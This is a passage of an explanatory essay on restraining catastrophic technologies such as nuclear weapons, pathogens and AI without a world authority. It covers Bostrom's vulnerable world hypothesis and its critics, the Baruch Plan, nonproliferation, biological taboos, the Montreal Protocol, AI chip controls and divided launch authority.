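# Restraining catastrophic technologies without a global control regime: divided authority, sunset clauses, accountability and the risk of centralised power

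## Why might only global control seem able to contain a catastrophic technology?

A catastrophic technology is one whose use, misuse or failure could devastate civilisation as a whole. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear case, and many people who study such dangers now add engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and scholars have argued since 1945 about how to control such technologies. Their proposals range from voluntary caution among inventors to a single authority that could give orders to every state. More modest proposals between these extremes include dividing control of a dangerous technology among several parties, letting rivals constrain one another, designing inspections that intrude no more than necessary, setting expiry dates on emergency powers, holding controllers accountable, and building defences good enough that less needs to be banned.

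In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that modest designs will not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed blessings, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

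### Easy nukes and the hypothesis

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, which is largely why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

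In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard cannot keep the secret, because he can't persuade colleagues of the danger without explaining it to them. If the American government then bans nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, physicists put out of work guess why, spies carry the answer abroad, and scientists elsewhere discover it for themselves. After a few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries, using informers, police raids and summary executions to enforce the policy. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

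The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the story. It holds that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of humanity, it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction, because the harm only has to be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures.

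The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems once vital national security interests are at stake.
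- Diverse motives. Many actors want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Black balls need not all resemble easy nukes, and Bostrom sorts the possibilities by what goes wrong.

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings on devastation. Ease and destructiveness trade off against each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might well survive. If the same team and the same year produced a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, one success anywhere would do it.
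- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors can do devastating harm and have an incentive to do it. Suppose Cold War navies had been able to track missile submarines easily, and nobody could have detected a launch in time. Whichever superpower struck first would have come off far better, and both would have known it. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could work similarly, if the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or give up its lead to a rival willing to take the risk.
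- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have reason to do a little damage, and the sum is devastating. Had the climate been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, ordinary driving and heating might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilisation by accident. The example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations fail. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. They got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

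### From four dangers to two gaps

Bostrom lists four possible ways to prevent such a catastrophe: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He argues that halting invention everywhere is unrealistic, that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, and that changing motives does little against a Type 1 technology that needs only one willing user. That leaves policing and governance, and he treats the present lack of both as two "governance gaps", one within states and one between them.

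Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what closing the gap inside states could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. The Orwellian names are deliberate. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output, and that savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it.

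Policing by individual states is not enough, which is why the argument calls for global control. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that declines to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, leaves everyone else exposed. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it is otherwise admirably run, to a failed state that harbours pirates. Some outside authority must therefore be able to compel it to act. For a Type 2a danger, the states themselves are the threat. Better control over their own citizens does not restrain them and may even make them more formidable in war.

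Bostrom thinks it is risky to wait until a catastrophic technology comes into view before preparing to control it. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain its destructive use the next, leaving hours or days to react. Surveillance systems take years to build, and international agreements can take decades. During the Cold War, he notes, both superpowers accepted that annihilation was possible and still achieved only limited disarmament. He therefore considers building the monitoring system early and leaving it mostly idle. He concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that somebody could activate to impose totalitarian rule, and suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use.

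### What the argument leaves open

Bostrom's claims are narrower than the call for mass surveillance that press coverage often made of them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says little about the downsides of policing and world governance because he considers them already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are weak. He does name several, including the capture of a world government by a pernicious ideology. He concludes that the hypothesis provides one reason in favour of both capacities, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, which he does not estimate.

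The argument depends heavily on the word "general". Bostrom holds that a general ability to stabilise the world, whatever technology is invented, requires both capacities. He considers the lesser measures (secrecy, restricted materials, deterrence, more caution) and finds a scenario in which each one fails. This shows that none of them works in every case, but not that they fail against the technologies people will actually face.

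In the easy-nukes world, lesser measures cannot cover for one another because they all fail together: the secret is out, the materials are in every kitchen, and punishment does not deter people who are ready to die. But that world combines several unlucky properties. Real nuclear weapons lack the most important one, because fissile material is scarce and hard to produce, so controlling it provides a good deal of safety. The case for global control therefore depends on how many future technologies will need only common materials, like the glass and battery in the thought experiment, and how many will need scarce ones like uranium, which cannot be determined from the urn metaphor.

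Bostrom himself recommends starting with targeted measures. In biology, he suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of key equipment, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers, so that customers don't need their own machines. He cautions that such measures cover only special cases and may work only for a time. Still, anyone who doubts that protection against every such technology is achievable or worthwhile can accept nearly all of his analysis and prefer to build protection one technology at a time.

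Bostrom claims only that policing and governance together would stabilise "most" vulnerabilities. They would not remove the danger in a Type 0 case, where, by definition, the key actors would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly, because they misjudge the risk. A world authority could make the same mistake, and its decision would affect everyone at once.

### Doubts about the premises

It is unclear whether destruction is getting easier for small groups. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or any of the other usual examples. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an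 index of weapon lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

This is useful evidence against a popular story, but it says little about the hypothesis, which requires only one black ball, not a trend. A chart of weapons up to 1932 would not have predicted fission. The observations are also at least eight years old, and a technology that replaced the missing support team would change the conclusion.

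Hanson's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that policy built on extreme and unlikely scenarios will be bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. One can imagine equally extreme scenarios in which too much governance is the disaster, and there is no obvious way to weigh the two sets against each other. He therefore wants people to search as diligently for new downsides of governance as for new upsides. Bostrom's best defence is that he never claimed to have weighed the two sets of scenarios, which is true but leaves the case for global control unfinished.

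Others argue that hardly anyone wants to kill a billion people. Most violent groups want something in particular, so governments can deter some and bargain with others, while cults that seek destruction for its own sake are few and tend to be less competent. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which at today's population means over 8,000 people. He adds that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. Their record supports his view that some groups want to cause mass destruction. It also supports the doubters' view that doing so is difficult, since neither group managed it with these weapons, but a Type 1 technology would remove that difficulty.

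Shrinking the residual, the pool of willing attackers, would also do little to reduce Type 1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between one and a million. Then 8,000 willing people would be enough in about 65 per cent of cases, and 4,000 in 60 per cent. The result depends on that wide range. If devastation were known to require several thousand separate attackers, halving the pool could leave too few.

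A third criticism, made by the astronomer Milan Ćirković in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is that the urn metaphor treats invention as nearly random, so policing and governance begin only after a dangerous technology exists. He would prefer to map the "tech tree" of which technologies lead to which, identify the black balls in advance and avoid developing them. He compares this to the work of a good car mechanic, who does not know every part of a car but understands how the groups of parts depend on one another. Some object that the space of technologies is too complex to map. Ćirković replies that experts have often declared feasible things impossible, and that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. Both replies are weak evidence that such a map is feasible, and nobody has made one yet.

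Bostrom already accepts part of the idea. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones and would, for example, discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. But he thinks this mainly delays the danger where protection stays much harder than destruction. Risk assessment can also create hazards, because a good map of catastrophic technologies would interest people who want to misuse them. Somebody would still have to stop every laboratory in the world from pursuing the research identified as dangerous, so the problem of compulsion remains.

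Ćirković also suggests that surveillance might enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the people it is meant to stop, if creeping totalitarianism embitters people enough to want the world destroyed. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so for now this is a hypothesis about radicalisation, though it deserves more study than it has had.

### Global control, and a third option

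A global control regime, in the strict sense, is a single authority able to compel every state, and through states every person, to obey limits on a technology. Much that people loosely call global control falls short of this. A national law can compel individuals, but only within that country. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it, but cannot compel a physicist in another country to keep it secret. A coalition can bind its members and refuse to trade with outsiders, but cannot give outsiders orders. A treaty binds only the states that join, and they can leave. The United States, long a leader in arms control, withdrew from several landmark agreements, as the political scientist Daniel Deudney notes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024).

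Such a regime can also be narrower than a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* defines as all humankind united under a common political authority. Cheneval, for instance, defends supranational control of nuclear weapons only, and expressly not a comprehensive world government. Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower could serve instead of a council of nations if it were dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency. His argument does need a regime with wide scope, though, because one limited to nuclear weapons would offer no protection if the next black ball were a microbe.

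Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), rejects the choice these arguments suggest between today's near-anarchy and an authority above the states. He argues that security means avoiding both extremes, because people can be killed by a foreign army or by their own government. In a 2008 review of the book, Takashi Inoguchi defines anarchy as the absence of authoritative order, hierarchy as order through subordination, and "negarchy", Deudney's coinage, as order that arises chiefly from mutual restraints.

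The historical model is the American Union between 1787 and 1861. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Deudney argues that the Union was neither an ordinary state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor an ordinary system of states, because its members lacked enough autonomy. The Union shows that such an order can exist, but it lasted only 74 years and ended in civil war. Deudney also grants that it depended partly on particular conditions of time and place.

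In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) says that nuclear weapons make it necessary to end anarchy among states but also block the usual way of doing so. States used to form when one group conquered its neighbours, but nobody can conquer a nuclear power without unbearable losses. The world also has no common enemy to unite it. The remaining option is for states to accept increasingly binding mutual restraints while cutting their arsenals and making them slower to use. One proposal, which the interview attributes to *Bounding Power*, is a world agency that holds part of the launch codes and releases it only when agreed conditions are met, so that no state could fire alone and the agency could not fire at all.

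The historian Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), thinks this cannot work. Bombs are small and easy to hide, so a state that disarms needs certainty that no rival is cheating, and only a world state with a monopoly of such weapons could provide it. In 1946, when Washington was considering international control of atomic energy, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not good enough. Stalin saw that Americans would dominate any agency with real powers. Craig expects Russia and China to see Deudney's liberal order in the same way, as a Pax Americana. Inoguchi, who is much more sympathetic to Deudney, also complains that the path to such an order is unclear.

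Deudney argues that existing arms control already works by mutual restraint, but he is not confident that it can go far enough or fast enough. He once expected that any use of nuclear weapons would shock the world into reform, and now thinks it might set off more arms racing instead.

Craig's objection supports global control less than it first seems to. He accepts that states will also refuse a world state if one of them effectively runs it, and the refusals of 1946 count against his own solution at least as much as against negarchy. Deudney's restraints, however, fit the danger from states much better than the danger from individuals. A shared launch code does nothing to stop five people with a pathogen, unless states also bind one another to police their own laboratories and find a way to check that they do.

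## Have dangerous technologies been restrained without a world authority?

In June 1946 the United States proposed a global control regime for atomic energy to the United Nations. The regime, which was never created, was close to what Bostrom's argument would require, but covered only one technology. Since then governments and scientists have used treaties, export rules, national laws, professional norms and threats to restrain dangerous technologies, with widely varying success. Nearly all production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has stopped. The ban on biological weapons did not stop one of its three founding sponsors from running a vast secret programme to make them.

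### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the report assumed inspection alone could not work. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and operate every uranium mine, refinery and plant that produced bomb material. The authority would spread these plants across many countries, so that no single state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

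Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman sent to negotiate, presented a tougher version. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed giving the Authority ownership or managerial control of all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security". The Authority would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought that only the best-informed body in the field could recognise an illicit bomb project.

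Ownership would also have made inspection simpler. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out, a national government would have broken the rules merely by possessing an enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have had to work out what the plant was for. Later arrangements gave up this advantage by allowing states to enrich uranium under inspection, and the long dispute over Iran has largely been about its intentions.

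Baruch insisted that no country should have a veto over penalties. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a violator only if all five permanent members agreed, so each could block its own punishment. Baruch estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as holding a bomb, separating bomb material or obstructing the Authority. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

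Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary Henry Wallace all thought the fight over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no voting rule would change that. Their point applies to most schemes for global control, because an authority without forces of its own stronger than any member's has to rely on its members' armies, and the members decide whether to send them.

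The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko replied within days with a plan to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, leave punishment to national law and keep the veto. This favoured the Soviet Union, because only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Baruch's plan favoured the United States, since it began with a survey of Soviet uranium while the Americans kept their weapons. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", the state of its research and the size of its ore reserves, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

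In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that negotiations continued until the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

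Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army and expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

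The underlying problem was that monitoring intrusive enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Stalin would have seen it as a threat to his state's survival. Better diplomacy would not have solved this. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only radically different circumstances could have produced agreement.

One failed plan cannot show that global control is impossible, especially since its terms favoured the country that wrote them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a warning by Boudreaux that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. Still, the plan had advantages that a future one may lack. The great powers had just fought a war as allies, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities.

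### The nuclear order that followed

Several partial measures replaced the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

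The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a pact with a 25-year term and no effective verification. France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed outside it. Governments strengthened it mostly after failures. In 1974 India tested a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate what they would sell. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA then gained wider rights of access, but only in states that agree to them.

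No single body enforces nuclear non-proliferation. The IAEA reports violations, the Security Council can impose sanctions, and suppliers can refuse to sell. The United States has protected allies such as South Korea and Taiwan while pressing them to abandon weapons work. Some states have used force, as Israel did against an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and as Israel and the United States did against Iranian sites in June 2025.

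Even civil nuclear power can work against proliferation. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that although reactors give a country more technical capacity to build weapons, they also make a parallel secret weapons programme easier to detect and make sanctions more expensive for a country that depends on foreign suppliers.

The order has been fairly good at limiting the number of nuclear states. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, so nine remain: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Inspection is now routine in most of the world. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and drew conclusions about 175 of them; the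 other 15 still had an old form of agreement for states with little nuclear material. The agency carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field that year, at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

It has been much worse at limiting the states that already have weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and expects the total, which has fallen since the Cold War, to start rising again. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and now has perhaps 60 warheads. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to Iran but had not regained full access, especially to the bombed sites.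 The NPT review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran and notes that a single regional issue also sank the 2015 and 2022 conferences.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence and luck probably both explain much of this, with some help from locks and procedures against unauthorised launch. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided on thin evidence that it was a false alarm. The world has only one 81-year record to learn from, and if it had ended in nuclear war, few people would be left to study it.

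### Biology: a pause, a broken treaty and two taboos

Nuclear programmes need large plants and scarce material, but most biological work doesn't. The record in biology is therefore a better guide to how restraint works when physical control is hard.

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried about bacteria that carried new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, and about DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows laboratories observed it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with a graded system in which riskier experiments required stricter containment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this system into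 guidelines in 1976 and banned a few kinds of experiment.

The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH funds, and the main sanction was losing funding. Companies followed them voluntarily. When Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval, he lost research grants. The NIH had already begun relaxing the guidelines in 1978, because experience suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared and that weakened laboratory strains survived poorly outside the laboratory. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

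Asilomar shows that scientists can pause research in a promising field and that rules can be relaxed when the evidence allows. But it was an easy case because the full moratorium lasted seven months, leaders of the field had called for it, and no army thought it would lose a war by waiting. Researchers could also soon do nearly everything they wanted under containment.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Trager (2022) explains in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that checking compliance seemed less important because some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they already had. The treaty on chemical weapons, which armies took more seriously as battlefield weapons, does provide for monitoring.

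The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists defected from 1989 onwards, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Negotiators later spent years drafting a system of inspections for the convention, which the United States rejected in 2001.

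Trager argues that the convention is still worth having. Only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and a scientist could not admit to working on them. That stigma probably discourages programmes, although Trager concedes that nobody can be sure what states would have built without the treaty. But the Soviet case is alarming for a catastrophic technology, because a programme with the workforce of a small city stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, and a modern one could need far fewer people.

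More than 70 countries prohibit heritable genome editing, which alters an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit, although no world body requires them to. The technology is not catastrophic, but it is a useful test of a taboo. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime.

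No one has since announced another such birth, so the norm seems to have held fairly well. It is under more pressure now. In 2025 three professional and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium, while start-ups such as Preventive raised money to develop embryo editing. The court also punished He only after the children were born. Punishment after the fact is tolerable when a violation harms a few people, but it would come too late if the violation were the release of a pathogen.

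The newest taboo is against creating "mirror" bacteria, which do not exist yet. The molecules of life have a handedness. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and natural DNA uses right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and natural predators might fail to control them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants. Some of these scientists had themselves hoped to build mirror cells. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work, but made an exception for research on mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs.

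They thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed which steps towards making one should be off limits. In 2026 the halt still depends on the consent of scientists and their funders, and no treaty enforces it. It has come unusually early, before any company has a product to defend or any army has a programme. That is an advantage, but the halt is recent and has barely been tested, because hardly anyone has yet been able to break it.

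### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful restraint has been on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs and similar substances. Every UN member has since joined, and the parties have eliminated about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

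No central authority forces countries to comply. Members may not trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers. Developing countries got later deadlines and, from the early 1990s, a fund to pay for new equipment. A country that falls behind usually gets help and a timetable first, under threat of losing its treaty privileges.

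Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 independent scientists using air samples reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, which the treaty's own reporting system had missed. Other teams traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Conditions were very favourable for phasing out CFCs. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, could sell the replacements. Customers wanted refrigeration and did not particularly care whether it used CFCs. Countries that gave up CFCs lost little, and no one gained a military advantage by cheating.

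### What the successes share

| Case | Producers | Visibility | Demand | Substitute | How well restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few; bomb material is scarce | Large plants, though some stayed hidden | Strong in a few states | An ally's protection | Spread limited to nine states; arsenals remain |
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories at first | Low | Strong | The same work under containment | Pause held; rules later relaxed |
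| Biological weapons | Potentially many | Low | Weak in most armies | Other weapons | Large Soviet violation |
| Heritable editing | Many capable clinics | Low until someone announces a birth | Modest so far | Embryo screening | One known violator |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Low | Weak | Work on mirror molecules | Hardly tested |
| CFCs | Few companies | High; air samples reveal emissions | Strong for the service, weak for the chemical | Good | About 99 per cent eliminated |

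Six cases cannot establish a general rule, and the labels are matters of judgement, but the cases suggest that having a substitute matters a great deal. Allied protection made it easier for some states to go without nuclear weapons, roughly as DuPont's new refrigerants made it easier for refrigerator makers to give up the old ones. Visibility also matters, because a violator can do more before others notice if the violation is easy to hide. The Soviet Union could hide germ laboratories far more easily than any state could hide a nuclear test.

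Several people have looked for more cases. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies, even when many contemporaries thought them inevitable. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft, and says many need much more study. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, adds civilian examples, including vaccine trials and the genetic modification of food, in which concern about safety or ethics seems to have slowed valuable work.

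Such lists can undercount or overcount restraint. People remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that stayed on paper, so restraint may be more common than it looks, as Maas suggests. But someone collecting cases of restraint will also pick up technologies that failed for ordinary reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also expensive and hard to justify once missiles existed. Delay isn't always restraint either. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928 and that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. This is good evidence that valuable inventions aren't developed automatically, but it isn't a case of restraint, because nobody was holding penicillin back.

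A more serious objection is that people only give up technologies that were never worth much. Grace partly concedes this for weapons, saying that nuclear, biological and chemical arms may just not be useful. The research group AI Impacts has tried to answer the objection by looking for technologies that people did not pursue despite large potential gains. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated and a longer set, including CFCs, that it has not.

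*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three cases. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Several countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it heavily. Drug companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to speed up the first covid vaccines, although this might have saved many thousands of lives.

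These benefits to society were large, but it is unclear who could have profited from them. A vaccine maker would not have earned most of the value of an earlier vaccine. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and estimates the real temptation at between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The cases also provide little evidence about military rivalry, since no country feared that an enemy would run vaccine trials first. The seven states that started nuclear weapons programmes but did not build a bomb are better evidence, though some of them had a powerful ally.

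### Which conditions AI meets

AI has one of the favourable features, at least for now. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) relies on this in its plan for restraint, under which governments would limit the computing power used in training, track chip production, and move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres.

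The plan would also restrict research into better general-purpose AI and into training spread across many sites, because progress on either could let developers get round the limits. If someone still created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run it. Controlling chips is therefore less dependable than controlling uranium, because new research can reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model but does not make plutonium easier to produce.

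Observers also can't tell what a data centre is doing just by seeing it. Korzekwa notes that a nuclear power plant is recognisable while still half-built, whereas a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

AI differs most from the technologies that were successfully restrained in the demand for it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead its development, that it already has great economic value, and that its strategic value has no obvious limit. The strategic value of nuclear weapons is limited because a state that can reliably retaliate after an attack gains little from more bombs. Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development path with nothing to sell along the way. AI developers sell products at every stage. A less capable system would meet many customers' needs, but not those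 of a government or company that wants to stay ahead of a rival.

Professional taboos have worked best in small, young fields. Korzekwa doubts that the method used against research on cooling the planet would work on AI, which already has a huge literature and many people who have built careers in it. AI may also leave less room for failure. The world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to nine countries and He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies, but if a single powerful AI system could cause a global disaster, controls as successful as those on nuclear weapons would not be enough.

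Grace replies that this demand depends on what people believe. If a kind of AI would probably ruin whoever built it, then building it is worth nothing to them, and no treaty is needed to prevent it. This is correct if developers agree about the danger, but getting them to agree is difficult. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown that atomic bombs were dangerous before diplomats first met to discuss them. The accident risks of AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, are subtler and depend more on theory, so developers may still disagree about them when they have to decide whether to stop.

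## Can control be divided so that no one holds it alone?

If AI developers disagree about when to stop, somebody has to decide for them, and anyone who can decide alone becomes a danger too. Distributed authority means that no person, firm or state can use, release or stop a technology alone. Bostrom suggested a similar arrangement for his surveillance system, and Deudney suggested one for nuclear launch codes. Armed forces have used a simple version for decades, and researchers now propose building it into AI chips.

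### Locks on nuclear weapons

Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon or acts on a launch order. In an American Minuteman missile control centre, the two officers on duty check the code in an incoming order against a sealed card, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. They then turn two launch keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre normally has to do the same before the missiles will launch.

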